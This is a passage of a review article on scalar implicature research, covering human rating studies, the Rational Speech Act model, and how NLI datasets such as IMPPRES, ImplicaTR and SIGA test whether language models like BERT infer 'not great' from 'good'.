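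A good correlation could come from accidental patterns in the sentences, so Schuster and colleagues looked at what the network had learned. They wrote 25 sentences about things like farmers milking goats, and made 32 versions of each. Predictions were higher for "some of the farmers" than for "some farmers", for subjects than for other positions, and for nouns without modifiers, as in the human data. When they added the network's predictions to Degen's regression, the effects of these three features mostly disappeared, so the predictions already contained that information. Much of the effect of deleting "some" disappeared too, although no single word marks it. The researchers suggest that the two uses of "some" occur in different contexts, which BERT's vectors reflect.

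The preceding conversation helped people but not the network. When 680 new participants rated the sentences without the conversation, their average ratings correlated with the original averages at only 0.68 and were closer to the middle of the scale, apparently because many participants were unsure. The network may have done as well as it did without the conversation because a sentence often contains clues to its context. For example, "I sold some of them" makes little sense unless somebody has already mentioned what "them" refers to.

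This network learned from hundreds of human ratings. Its success means that the wording of a sentence holds much of the information needed to predict the inference, but a model without this training might not use that information.

### Twenty-five adjective pairs on Twitter

Breheny, Sun and Tian applied Degen's task to tweets in *Rates of scalar inferences beyond ‘some’*, an early report of a study published in full in 2023. They used 28 of the 43 scales from the original scalar diversity study, including 25 adjective pairs. They left out tweets where the weak word was in a question, an "if" clause or the scope of negation, because the inference seldom arises there.

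Twenty of the weak words had at least two meanings, so the researchers paid 80 people to sort the tweets by meaning. For example, "old" is on the same scale as "ancient" in "old abandoned train station", but in "my old boss" it means "former", and "ancient" isn't a stronger way to say that. The researchers then picked 50 suitable tweets for each scale. Each of 550 participants rated one tweet per scale, and the researchers counted a rating of 5 or more as drawing the implicature.

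Implicature rates ranged from 27% for adequate/good to 86% for sometimes/always. They varied significantly less between scales than in the original study, which tested the same 28 scales with short invented sentences. Adjectives produced more implicatures than in that study, while "some", "possible" and "allowed" produced far fewer. Still, scales with high rates in one study tended to have high rates in the other (r = 0.81).

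The studies also differed in task and response scale. The paraphrase task avoids the negative strengthening that can hide implicatures in the older yes-or-no question, and the scale lets a hesitant participant choose 5 out of 7 without committing to a "yes". Both differences would raise the rates for adjectives, so real sentences may account for only part of the narrowing. Real sentences better explain the lower rate for "some", which agrees with Degen's results.

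### Smart employees and smart scientists

A cleaner test keeps the adjectives and the question the same and changes only one word of the sentence. In *Scalar implicature rates vary within and across adjectival scales*, Aparicio and Ronai (2025) changed the subject noun.

They started with 77 pairs from earlier studies, all with a relative adjective as the weak term, and checked whether each pair formed a scale. In one test, 40 people judged whether it was odd to respond to "Charlie is smart" with "and even brilliant!", and to "Charlie is brilliant" with "and even smart!". In the other, 40 more people judged whether "smart, but not brilliant" and "brilliant, but not smart" were contradictory. A pair passed if more than 60% of the answers on each test were the expected ones. Only 48 pairs passed, including smart/brilliant but not intelligent/brilliant or content/happy, which were both in the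 original diversity study.

A pair that failed was not necessarily useless. People were expected to call the "even smart" type of response odd, but across all pairs only 49% of answers did. Aparicio and Ronai suspect that people were thinking of other meanings of the weak word. For example, "Meg is great, and even nice!" makes sense if "nice" means "kind".

Next, 100 people saw the strong adjectives and wrote down a noun for someone or something likely to have each property. For each scale, the researchers chose a "biased" noun that many people had named, such as "scientist" for "brilliant", and a "neutral" noun that hardly anyone had, such as "employee". Three scales had no suitable nouns, which left 45.

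Another 61 people rated, from 0 to 100, how likely employees and scientists were to be brilliant, and did the same for the other scales. Biased nouns scored 24 points higher than neutral ones on average. But for six scales, including hot/boiling and tough/impossible, the biased noun scored lower. An adjective can bring a noun to mind even if it usually doesn't describe that noun. For example, "boiling" suggests water, but most water isn't boiling.

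Either noun could plausibly have produced more implicatures than the other. If scientists are often brilliant, "brilliant" is an obvious word to use for one, so a listener who hears a scientist called "smart" might infer that this one is not brilliant. But a listener who expects scientists to be brilliant may be reluctant to draw that conclusion.

In the main experiment, 71 people read sentences such as "The employee is smart", spoken by Mary, and said whether they would conclude that Mary thinks the employee is not brilliant. Averaged over the 45 scales, 26% said yes for the neutral nouns and 22% for the biased nouns. This difference was small but statistically significant, and it appeared again in a larger experiment. The rate was higher for the neutral noun on 25 scales in the main experiment and on 34 in the larger one.

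The average hides large differences between scales. In this table, each arrow runs from the neutral noun to the biased noun:

| Scale | Rated likelihood of the strong property | Implicature, first experiment | Implicature, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm/hot | 56 → 99 | 64% → 16% | 61% → 24% |
| large/gigantic | 29 → 90 | 38% → 9% | 34% → 15% |
| old/ancient | 33 → 79 | 23% → 13% | 32% → 12% |
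| cheap/free | 17 → 47 | 87% → 91% | 93% → 92% |
| good/excellent | 37 → 46 | 31% → 51% | 35% → 48% |
| smart/brilliant | 35 → 72 | 0% → 13% | 10% → 14% |

For warm/hot, the noun made a difference of nearly 50 points in the first experiment. Cheap/free scored so high with both nouns that there was little room for an effect. Good/excellent showed the opposite of the predicted effect both times, though its two nouns differed by only 9 points in likelihood. Smart/brilliant, the paper's running example, also showed the opposite effect, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

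Across all 90 combinations of scale and noun, the implicature rate was lower when the strong property was more likely (r = −0.42). This correlation overstates the evidence for an effect of the noun, because it also reflects differences between scales. For example, few things are free, impossible or perfect, and the scales with these words have high implicature rates with either noun. Comparing two nouns on the same scale gives better evidence, and the average effect in that comparison is modest.

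The true effect might be larger. "The employee is not brilliant" sounds more like calling someone rather dim than "The scientist is not brilliant" does. If people hear it that way, the question misses more implicatures for employees than for scientists. Aparicio and Ronai raised this possibility but did not test it.

### How expecting heat weakens "not hot"

The Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, predicts that expectations should work in this direction. It turns Grice's reasoning into probabilities by imagining a listener who reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a literal-minded listener. For a state of the world s and an utterance u:

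Literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) if u is literally true in s, and 0 otherwise

Speaker: S(u | s) ∝ L₀(s | u)^α

Pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

The prior, P(s), is the probability that listeners give to the state before anyone speaks. The literal listener only rules out states in which the utterance is false. The speaker prefers utterances that would lead this listener to the true state. The exponent α, called rationality, sets how strong that preference is. At α = 1, the speaker chooses utterances in direct proportion to L₀. The pragmatic listener infers from the utterance which state probably led the speaker to choose it.

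Take the earlier example of coffee that is either merely warm or hot, and a speaker who can say only "warm" or "hot". With α = 1, the calculation runs as follows for the equal priors used there and for a listener who expects hot coffee:

| Step | Hot and merely warm equally likely | Hot coffee expected |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of hot | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Literal listener's probability of hot after "warm" | 0.5 | 0.8 |
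| Literal listener's probability of hot after "hot" | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that a speaker with hot coffee says "warm" | 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1) = 0.33 | 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 1) = 0.44 |
| Chance that a speaker with merely warm coffee says "warm" | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of "merely warm" after "warm" | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 |
| Weight of "hot" after "warm" | 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.17 | 0.8 × 0.44 = 0.36 |
| Pragmatic listener's probability of "not hot" | 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.17) = 0.75 | 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.36) = 0.36 |

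Hearing "warm" raises the probability of "not hot" from 0.5 to 0.75 in the first case and from 0.2 to 0.36 in the second. The second listener's probability ends up lower mainly because it started lower.

"Warm" is also weaker evidence for "not hot" in the second case. A literal listener who expects hot coffee still gives it a probability of 0.8 after hearing "warm", so a speaker with hot coffee gains less by saying "hot" and says "warm" more often. Hearing "warm" therefore multiplies the odds of "not hot" by 2.25, compared with 3 when the priors are equal. This contradicts the idea that not using an expected word should be especially informative.

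The likelihood ratings for warm/hot allow a rough check. Priors of 0.56 and 0.99 give probabilities of 0.69 and 0.02 for "not hot", and in the first experiment 64% and 16% of people, respectively, said yes. The percentage falls with the higher prior, as predicted, but the percentages and probabilities are not strictly comparable, since a listener who thinks "not hot" has a probability of 0.69 still has to answer yes or no.

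The same calculation fails badly for smart/brilliant. With the likelihood rating for employees as the prior, the model gives "not brilliant" a probability of 0.88, but nobody in the first experiment drew that inference and only 10% did in the second. In this simple form of the model, scales differ only in their priors, so it can explain an effect of the noun but not most of scalar diversity.

Other evidence also suggests that the model gives priors too much weight. In a 2015 experiment on "some", which Aparicio and Ronai describe, Degen, Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman compared sentences such as "Some of the marbles sank" and "Some of the feathers sank". People expect all marbles to sink, so the model predicts a much weaker "not all" inference for marbles. The inference was weaker for marbles, but by much less than predicted. The researchers proposed an extension in which listeners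 who hear something odd revise their beliefs about the world. Bart Geurts had argued earlier that implausibility isn't enough to stop the inference. A reader told that Cleo threw all her marbles into a swimming pool and that "some of them sank to the bottom" still concludes that the others did not.

### Does the noun move the thresholds?

Aparicio and Ronai also tested whether the noun changes how far apart the two adjectives are in strength. People draw the inference more often when the adjectives are far apart. A scientist might have to be cleverer than an employee to count as smart, but not much cleverer to count as brilliant, because "brilliant" is close to the top of the scale. The two thresholds would then be closer together for scientists, and people would draw the inference less often.

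The researchers could not ask people for thresholds directly, so they used ratings as a stand-in. Participants read "The employee is brilliant" and rated from 0 to 100 how smart the employee was. Others read "The employee is smart" and answered the same question. This second group might have understood "smart" as "smart but not brilliant", which would lower their ratings. The researchers therefore also asked these participants whether they inferred "not brilliant", and dropped the ratings of those who did. They calculated the distance for each noun as

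d = (mean rating for strong term − mean rating for weak term) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The average distance was 0.37 for neutral nouns and 0.33 for biased ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ratings were higher for biased nouns, but by similar amounts for weak and strong adjectives. Scales with larger distances had somewhat higher implicature rates (r = 0.23), and the noun did not significantly change this relationship.

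The null result is not conclusive. Participants may have compared smart scientists only with other scientists, which would hide a shift in the thresholds, although the higher ratings for biased nouns count against this. Aparicio and Ronai (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in an earlier conference paper with the same title, *Scalar implicature rates vary within and across adjectival scales*. They found that implicature rates changed more on scales where the noun changed the distance more (r = 0.36).

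That paper measured distance differently. To prevent the implicature, it had participants read "The employee is smart, possibly brilliant", and the added words may have raised the ratings. It also divided the difference in ratings by the product of the two standard deviations, which makes the result depend on the units of the rating scale. The 2025 method avoids both problems, so its null result deserves more weight. For now, the likelihood of the strong property better explains the noun effect.

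### What a single sentence can get wrong

The original diversity study tested three sentences per scale, such as "That house is old", "That mirror is old" and "That table is old", and found no significant differences. But only ten people saw each sentence, and with groups that small, even six "yes" answers against two is not a significant difference. The nouns also came from people who had completed sentences like "The ___ is old but it isn't ancient". This favours things that plausibly aren't ancient, so nouns that strongly suggest the stronger property had little chance of appearing.

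Most later studies used one sentence per scale. This doesn't make scalar diversity an illusion, because biased nouns could have produced it only if they turned up mainly on the scales with low rates. Aparicio and Ronai also note that scales keep roughly the same order whether researchers use two, three or fifty sentences for each.

For individual pairs, though, one sentence can be badly misleading. In their first experiment, the implicature rate for warm/hot was twice the rate for good/excellent with the neutral nouns, but less than a third of it with the biased nouns. Someone who wrote a single sentence for each pair could have found a higher rate for either one. A language model that inferred "not hot" from "warm" 60% of the time would be close to the human rate for one noun and more than 40 points above it for the other. Testers therefore need several sentences for each pair and human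 judgments of those same sentences.

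## IMPPRES: sentence pairs built from templates

Sentences from tweets and telephone calls differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what a model is responding to. Jeretič and colleagues avoided this problem by using a program to build sentences from templates. Their dataset, IMPPRES, was the first large test of whether NLI models draw scalar implicatures. It has more than 25,000 sentence pairs, though the paper's abstract gives 32,000. Part of it tests presuppositions, facts a speaker takes for granted. For example, someone who says "Jo's cat yawned" presupposes that Jo has a cat.

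### Four sentences, twelve pairs

A template fixes the order of the parts of a sentence, and the program fills each part from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. The vocabulary lists grammatical features, so that the program can, for example, make verbs agree with their subjects. The implicature part covers six types of trigger, the word or phrase that gives rise to the inference:

| Trigger | Premise | What it suggests |
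|---|---|---|
| Determiners | Some skateboards tipped over | Not all skateboards tipped over |
| Connectives | These cats or those fish appear | Only one of the two groups appears |
| Modals | Jerry could wake up | Jerry didn't need to wake up |
| Numerals | Ten bananas were scorching | One hundred bananas weren't scorching |
| Adjectives | Banks are fine | Banks are not great |
| Verbs | Dawn went towards the hills | Dawn did not get to the hills |

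For each type, the program generated 100 paradigms of 12 pairs each, which makes 1,200 pairs for adjectives and 7,200 in all. The 12 pairs in a paradigm come from four sentences. For the adjectives in the table, these are "Banks are fine", "Banks are great", "Banks are not great" and "Banks are not fine". Each sentence is the premise for each of the other three.

Six of the pairs are targets, for which the literal and pragmatic readings require different labels. Jeretič and colleagues recorded both labels, so they did not have to decide which reading was right. The third label, such as "entailment" for "Banks are fine" paired with "Banks are great", fits neither reading. A model guessing at random would choose each of the three labels a third of the time.

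The other six pairs are controls, such as "Banks are great" with "Banks are not fine". The two sentences contradict each other on either reading.

### What a model could have learned from MNLI

Jeretič and colleagues tested models trained on MNLI, so they first checked whether MNLI contains examples of the inference. Three annotators, with a combined 17 years of training in formal semantics and pragmatics, read 200 randomly chosen pairs from its development set. They noted whether each pair was connected by an implicature or presupposition and, if so, what kind.

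At least two annotators agreed on only three implicatures and eight presuppositions. The three implicatures were looser inferences that depended on knowledge of the world rather than on a scale such as some/all or good/great. Although at least one annotator had tagged 42% of the pairs, many of these tags were no use for training, because either the tag didn't fit the inference or the pair would have had the same label without the inference. Jeretič and colleagues concluded that a model could reliably learn a pragmatic inference from only 19 of the pairs tagged as implicatures.

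An MNLI-trained model has therefore been trained on many labelled sentence pairs, but almost none of them show whether "not all" should count as following from "some". If the model answers pragmatically, that must come largely from its earlier training on ordinary text. Jeretič and colleagues find this plausible, because people write for readers who draw such inferences, which may leave patterns in the text. If the model answers literally, the reason may be that nothing indicated that the task called for the pragmatic reading.

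However, the sample had only 200 pairs. Finding no scalar implicatures in it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, so MNLI, which has more than 400,000 pairs, could still contain thousands of them. Researchers later searched MNLI directly for adjective pairs.

### BERT on "some" and "all"

The simplest of the three models added up the vectors of the words in each sentence, ignoring word order. InferSent processed the words in sequence with an LSTM, and the third model was BERT-large. After training on MNLI, the models reached 49.6%, 67.6% and 86.6% accuracy, respectively, on its development set. BERT was also the only one to pass the controls, with near-perfect scores for all six types of trigger, so its results on the targets are the easiest to interpret.

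On the some/all targets, 55% of BERT's answers were pragmatic, 36% were literal and 9% fitted neither reading. The last figure rules out random guessing and always answering "contradiction", since either would have put it at 33%. Always answering "contradiction" passes every control and gives the pragmatic answer to four of the six targets. BERT evidently had a fairly good grasp of how "some" and "all" are related, but it didn't stick to one reading.

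BERT gave the pragmatic answer more often when "some" was in the premise and "all" in the hypothesis than in the reverse order, where the pragmatic answer rejects a hypothesis that follows logically from the premise. Negation generally made pragmatic answers less frequent. They were less common when "some" was paired with "not all" than with "all", and less common still when "not all" was in the premise and "some" in the hypothesis.

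Jeretič and colleagues suggest that "some" with "all" may be easier because the pair presents both words of the scale explicitly, though "some" with "not all" also contains both words. BERT may also tend to label two sentences a contradiction when they differ only in their quantifier, which is the pragmatic answer for "some" with "all". That tendency would not produce the pragmatic answer for "some" with "not all", which is "entailment". Pragmatic answers to that pair are therefore better evidence that a model draws the inference, and BERT gave fewer of them.

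Published summaries of this result can easily mislead readers. In their abstract, Jeretič and colleagues say that BERT "reliably treats scalar implicatures triggered by 'some' as entailments". In *SIGA*, which introduces a dataset of adjective implicatures from web text, Nizamani, Schuster and Demberg (2024) say that BERT "rarely predicted that some entails not all". "Reliably" is too strong, because BERT gave pragmatic answers 55% of the time across the targets. "Rarely" may refer to the lower rate for "some" with "not all", but it is misleading as a summary because BERT answered pragmatically more often than literally.

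### BERT on adjectives

BERT's answers for adjectives fitted neither the literal nor the pragmatic pattern. Jeretič and colleagues found that they were consistent with treating the two adjectives on a scale, such as "good" and "excellent", as synonyms. The table compares the two expected patterns with the answers of an imaginary model that takes "fine" and "great" to mean exactly the same:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Literal | Pragmatic | Synonyms |
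|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | great | neutral | contradiction | entailment |
| great | fine | entailment | contradiction | entailment |
| fine | not great | neutral | entailment | contradiction |
| not great | fine | neutral | entailment | contradiction |
| not great | not fine | neutral | contradiction | entailment |
| not fine | not great | entailment | contradiction | entailment |

The imaginary model's answers match the literal column twice and never match the pragmatic column. But it accepts the step from "great" to "fine" only because it would accept any exchange of the two words, including the step from "fine" to "great", which a literal reader does not accept. The totals alone could therefore wrongly suggest that the model reads literally a third of the time.

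BERT's wrong answers also cannot show that it is unable to reason about what a speaker left unsaid. If BERT does not treat "great" as stronger than "fine", it has no reason to infer that a speaker who says "fine" is holding anything back. Jeretič and colleagues therefore do not classify BERT as literal or pragmatic on adjectives. They conclude that BERT did not learn the adjectives' order of strength from MNLI, and leave open whether it could learn that order through explicit training.

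The controls could not have revealed this problem. They pair "fine" or "great" with "not fine" or "not great", and a model that treats the adjectives as synonyms correctly labels every such pair a contradiction. BERT's near-perfect score on them shows that it could handle negation, but not that it could distinguish the stronger adjective from the weaker one.

As with the adjectives, BERT seemed to treat "or" and "and" as synonyms, and it did the same with the verbs in each pair. Its answers for "can" and "have to" were spread over all three labels. Its answers for numerals did not consistently fit either an "at least ten" or an "exactly ten" reading. So the evidence that BERT draws scalar implicatures comes from a single scale, some/all.

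### A fourth label in Turkish

Mustafa Kürşat Halat's ImplicaTR (2024) gives scalar implicature its own label, separate from entailment, neutral and contradiction. According to the project description on Ecosyste.ms' *implicatr* page, the dataset has 19,350 pairs of Turkish sentences, which Halat created semi-synthetically. The pairs cover adjectives, verbs, quantifiers, modals and numerals. The adjective category has 15 scales with 30 sets of sentences each, and every set yields eight pairs, 3,600 in total.

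The construction resembles that of IMPPRES. Each set starts from four sentences, which in one example mean "I will probably listen to this song", "It is certain that I will listen to this song" and the negation of each. Halat used eight of the twelve possible pairs, two for each label, and left out those that set a sentence against its own negation. Applied to the banks, the scheme gives these labels:

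| Label | Pairs, premise first |
|---|---|
| Entailment | great → fine; not fine → not great |
| Neutral | fine → great; not great → not fine |
| Contradiction | great → not fine; not fine → great |
| Implicature | fine → not great; not great → fine |

This labelling separates implicature from logical entailment, as Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch wanted, but it works only when the hypothesis states the inference. A reader who infers "not great" from "fine" should label "fine" with "not great" as implicature, and should also reject "great". That rejection is an error in ImplicaTR, which labels "fine" with "great" as neutral. To get both pairs right, a model has to draw the inference for the first pair and ignore it for the second. This tests whether the model can classify sentence relations as a linguist would, which is a different skill from understanding a speaker.

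Halat also wrote sentences that apply the standard tests for implicature. One cancels the inference from "probably" by adding that listening to the song is in fact certain, another leaves it open ("and it may be certain"), and a third reinforces it ("but it is not certain"). The language model Gemini Pro 1.5 produced an English version, using fixed translations of the words on each scale so that it could not translate a weak term and a strong term with the same English word.

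The dataset is split into 12,309 training pairs, 3,153 validation pairs and 3,888 test pairs. Jeretič and colleagues advised against training on IMPPRES because a model can exploit the simple regularities of sentences made from templates. The same risk applies here, because in each set of four adjective sentences, the combination of weak and strong terms and negations completely determines the label. A model could learn these eight combinations in training and do well on the test without inferring what a speaker meant.

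### Whether people would agree with the labels

The labels in IMPPRES come from linguistic theory, and Jeretič and colleagues did not check whether people draw the inferences. Nizamani and colleagues object mainly to this, and also point out that the sentences have little context. Some of the sentences are odd in themselves, as Jeretič and colleagues acknowledge with the example "Sabrina only reveals this pasta".

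Besides lacking context, IMPPRES gives every scale the same pragmatic labels, which is a problem for adjectives because it ignores scalar diversity. A model that matched people on small/tiny would look literal, and one that always answered pragmatically would look better than it should.

Negative strengthening causes a further difficulty, because four of the six targets for fine/great contain "not great". Under the labeling scheme, "not great" suggests "fine", just as "not all" suggests "some". But more than half of the people in Benz and colleagues' study took "not excellent" to suggest "not good". In IMPPRES, those people would answer "entailment" for a premise with "not excellent" and a hypothesis with "not good". That answer counts as neither literal nor pragmatic, and a model that treated the two words as synonyms would also give it. Some of BERT's apparent mistakes on these pairs could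 therefore agree with human judgments. Negative strengthening can't explain BERT's answer that "fine" entails "great", because that pair contains no negation.

For a later benchmark, *PUB*, Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024) turned 2,100 implicature pairs from IMPPRES into multiple-choice questions and had three fluent English speakers answer a sample of 100. The correlation between the speakers' answers and the official labels was only 0.40, on a measure where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. The correlation for a task on recognising sarcasm was 0.94. The sample is too small to support conclusions about particular adjectives, but it suggests that people often disagree with the labels.

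Templates can also make a model look better or worse than it is. In *NOPE*, Parrish, Schuster and colleagues (2021) compared models on presuppositions in IMPPRES and in naturally occurring sentences. For sentences like "Sue learned why Candice testified", which presupposes that Candice testified, accuracy was nearly perfect in IMPPRES but lower in natural text, where, unlike in the templates, the context sometimes cancels the presupposition. With number words, however, the models did extremely badly on IMPPRES, apparently because its hypotheses contained the word "exactly". One badly chosen word in a template can affect all hundred paradigms generated from it.

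Templates give the researcher control. Every paradigm contains the same twelve combinations, so Jeretič and colleagues could reverse a pair or add a negation and see how BERT's answers changed. They needed the reversed pairs to see that BERT treated weak and strong adjectives as interchangeable, and natural text seldom provides such matched sentences. Researchers still use IMPPRES for this kind of comparison, mostly for words other than adjectives. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes its items for "some", "or" and modals from IMPPRES, but its items for scales such as good/excellent come from the scalar diversity studies, which include human inference rates.

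## SIGA: a dataset built from web text with "good but not great"

Nizamani and colleagues built SIGA (Scalar Implicatures with Gradable Adjectives) from naturally occurring sentences on the web and based its labels on the judgments of people who read the sentences. In IMPPRES, by contrast, a program assembled the sentences, and the labels follow from linguistic theory.

The researchers found the sentences by searching for a phrase in which writers state the inference themselves, as in "These shows were good but not great". Removing "but not great" leaves "These shows were good", so readers have to infer that the writer didn't think the shows were great. Because the full sentence states the writer's opinion, the researchers can check whether readers infer it.

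### A phrase that puts the weaker word first

People write "good but not great" and hardly ever "great but not good", so "but not" usually shows which of two adjectives is weaker. Van Miltenburg (2015) used this to look for new scales in *Detecting and ordering adjectival scalemates*. He searched a web corpus of three billion words for "but not" and five similar patterns, such as "if not" and "or at least", and collected the adjectives that filled the gaps. The search returned 32,470 pairs. Warm/hot and difficult/impossible appeared in five or six of the patterns. But 29,593 pairs appeared in only one, including good/inadequate and affordable/scalable, which are not scales.

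The phrase "but not" is more dependable when the researcher already knows which words are related. In *The role of relevance for scalar diversity*, Pankratz and van Tiel (2021) took six weak adjectives for size, quality and temperature and counted how often various phrases joined them to a stronger word or to their opposite. "But not" joined them to the stronger word 853 times and to the opposite 86 times. "Between ... and ..." joined them to the stronger word 71 times and to the opposite 1,476 times.

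Nizamani and colleagues therefore started from known pairs. They took these from de Melo and Bansal (2013), in *Good, Great, Excellent*, who had built an algorithm for ranking adjectives by strength. The algorithm first scores each pair of words a and b by how often they occur in telling phrases on the web:

score(a, b) = [(W_ab − S_ab) − (W_ba − S_ba)] ÷ (count(a) × count(b))

W_ab is the relative frequency of phrases that put the weaker word first, such as "a but not b", and S_ab is the same for phrases that put the stronger word first, such as "not a, just b". W_ba and S_ba are the frequencies with the two words swapped. A positive score means a is probably the weaker word. The algorithm then places every word between 0 and 1 in the way that best fits this evidence, so it can order two words that never occur together by comparing each with a third.

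To test the algorithm against human rankings, de Melo and Bansal gathered groups of related adjectives from the lexical database WordNet. They split up any group whose words weren't linked by phrases like "good but not great". Two native speakers then ranked the words in each group, with ties allowed, and agreed on 78% of the pairs.

Nizamani and colleagues say they used 88 pairs from this work. De Melo and Bansal's test set contains 569 pairs in 88 groups, so 88 may be the number of groups they used, not pairs. They can't have taken just one pair from each group, because SIGA has both uncommon/unusual and uncommon/extraordinary, which come from the same group.

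Either way, few of the pairs are in the dataset. This is less surprising given de Melo and Bansal's counts, which came from nearly a trillion words of web text. For 291 of their 569 pairs, the phrases didn't show which word was stronger, mostly because the two words never appeared in any of them. But "good, but not great" occurred 24,492 times.

### From a web page to a test item

The source of the sentences was C4, a large collection of English web pages that Google researchers cleaned up for training language models. The search for a weak adjective, "but not" and its stronger partner gave about 10,000 hits. Nizamani and colleagues sampled 1,600 of them and kept up to two preceding sentences for context. The item about the shows then came about as follows:

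1. The writer's sentence is "These shows were good but not great".
2. Deleting "but not great" leaves "These shows were good". Together with the preceding sentences, this is the premise.
3. Replacing "good" with "great" gives the hypothesis, "These shows were great".
4. Annotators judge whether someone who has read the premise would believe the hypothesis.

Readers who infer "not great" from "good" should reject the hypothesis. Negative strengthening can't distort their answers, because the hypothesis contains no "not".

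Using C4 has a drawback for testing newer models, because developers have trained many language models on it. A model's training data may include the original sentence with "but not great", so the model could get the item right from memory.

### From slider positions to labels

Crowd workers gave their judgments on a slider from 0 to 100. Some people save the ends of a slider for certainties, while others go all the way to one end for anything fairly likely. Nizamani and colleagues therefore also had the workers rate already labeled pairs from MNLI, and used these ratings to work out where each worker's answers changed from contradiction to neutral and from neutral to entailment.

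Suppose Ana rates the known contradictions below 20 and the known entailments above 70, while Ben rates them below 40 and above 60, respectively. If both set the slider to 30 for the shows, Ana's answer counts as neutral and Ben's as contradiction.

This is fairer than using the same cut-off points for everyone, but it depends on the MNLI labels being right. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had new raters judge 100 MNLI pairs on a slider, then divided the slider into three equal parts. A majority of raters agreed with the original label for only about 71% of the pairs. Personal cut-off points might have raised that figure, but some of the disagreement is probably about the sentences themselves.

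MNLI's writers wrote each hypothesis to fit a particular label, but nobody wrote SIGA hypotheses such as "These shows were great" that way. Cut-off points from MNLI may therefore suit SIGA less well.

An item needed a majority of 60% for one label. Nizamani and colleagues report that 17.15% of the items had no such majority, which would be about 274 of the 1,600, yet they removed 500, or 31%. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The percentage may refer to a different total, since no whole number of items out of 1,600 comes to 17.15%. The researchers may also have treated close votes inconsistently, because three answers out of five are exactly 60%, which meets a rule of "at least 60%" but not "more than 60%".

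The rest of the arithmetic works, since two rounds of expert annotation removed 39 and then 52 of the remaining 1,100 items, leaving 1,009. The second round removed sentences that the deletion had ruined. Some now consisted of a single word, such as "Great." Others had changed their meaning. In "So small but not tiny", "so" probably just introduces a remark, but "So small" sounds like an exclamation about size.

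### Three labels for the same two adjectives

The final labels divide as follows. In all three examples the weak adjective is "good" and the hypothesis has "great" in its place.

| Label | Items | Share | What the passage says first | Last sentence of the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 475 | 47% | Opinions are very mixed, but some people came back several times | "The quality was mentioned as good." |
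| Neutral | 118 | 12% | After cramping at a marathon in March, a runner switched from a 50-mile race to a 50-kilometre one | "My training leading up to the race was good." |
| Entailment | 416 | 41% | A runner felt pretty good and ran 17 miles at a steady pace | "My quad felt good." |

The labels record how readers interpreted each passage after the words denying the stronger adjective were deleted. All 1,009 writers had made that denial, so labels based on what the writers meant would all be "contradiction". Readers inferred the deleted "not great", or its equivalent for another pair, in only 47% of the items, and in 41% they concluded the opposite of what the writer had said.

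The 47% covers only items that survived the filtering. The 475 contradictions are 30% of all 1,600 passages in the sample. Some readers may have drawn the inference for many of the 500 excluded items, but too few to determine the label.

The 416 entailments are harder to explain than the neutral items. A literal reader of "My quad felt good" should leave open whether it felt great, and a pragmatic reader should infer that it didn't, so neither should label the pair an entailment. Nizamani and colleagues take these labels to mean that annotators saw the two adjectives as synonymous. That is plausible here, since few people care whether a runner's quad felt good or great.

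Readers can accept the hypothesis without thinking that "good" and "great" mean the same thing. "Good" makes "great" more likely by ruling out "bad". Suppose a reader initially gives the leg a 40% chance of having felt bad, 30% of merely good and 30% of great. Taken literally, "My quad felt good" removes the first possibility and raises the chance of "great" to 50%. Learning that the runner has just covered 17 miles could raise it further, until the reader sets the slider past the cut-off for entailment. An implicature would lower the chance of "great", but in this passage it was evidently too weak to keep the slider below the cut-off.

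Context can also produce a contradiction with little help from the adjective. In the first example, the remark about "very mixed opinions" already gives readers a reason to doubt that the quality was great, so they might have rejected the hypothesis even without the last sentence. Nizamani and colleagues treat every contradiction as a scalar implicature, but to be sure, they would need ratings of the same passages without the weak adjective. If the ratings were lower with "good" than without it, that would show that the word itself contributed to the contradiction.

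### Why the writers bothered to add "but not great"

The search found only passages in which the writer explicitly said "not great", and whether writers say this may depend on what readers would have inferred anyway. The 47% therefore doesn't estimate how often "good" suggests "not great" on the web.

Suppose 100 writers all think a show was good but not great, and 60 of them are writing in contexts where readers would infer this from "good" alone. If everyone adds "but not great", the search finds 100 sentences, and readers of the shortened versions recover the writer's opinion in 60% of them. If the 60 add the phrase only half the time because they see little need for it, while the other 40 always add it, the search finds 70 sentences, and readers recover the opinion in 30 of them, or 43%. The percentage falls even though readers are just as good at drawing the inference.

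Writers may also add "but not great" where the difference between good and great matters most, as in a review that explains why a restaurant lost a star. Readers draw the inference more readily in such passages, so this would raise SIGA's rate.

The evidence from Pankratz and van Tiel favours relevance for pairs of words, because the pairs that writers contrast more often also have higher implicature rates. This doesn't settle the matter for SIGA, because "good but not great" could be common because the distinction often matters, even if writers leave out "but not great" in particular cases where it would be obvious.

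An unfiltered sample would avoid the problem. Degen took her sentences with "some" from ordinary conversation, whether or not the speaker had "not all" in mind, and Breheny, Sun and Tian did much the same with adjectives in tweets. But nobody knows what those speakers and writers thought about the stronger statement. SIGA has this information, but it contains no passages whose writers thought the show was great and happened to call it good. A reader who always inferred "not great" would agree with every writer in the dataset, so agreement with the writers can't be used to tell whether someone draws the inference too often.

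### What else the deletion takes away

"But not great" gives information and expresses a reservation. Pankratz and van Tiel illustrate the difference with a party. "Most people liked the party, so that's great" sounds natural, but "Most but not all people liked the party, so that's great" sounds odd, because "but not all" draws attention to those who didn't. With "most" alone, the listener may still infer that not everyone liked the party, but this implicature doesn't weaken the praise.

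The same thing happens in SIGA. A writer who calls a show "good but not great" is usually criticizing it, but "These shows were good" sounds like a recommendation. Readers who accept "These shows were great" may be responding to praise that the deletion created. Some of the 416 entailments could therefore be reasonable responses to sentences the original writers would not have written.

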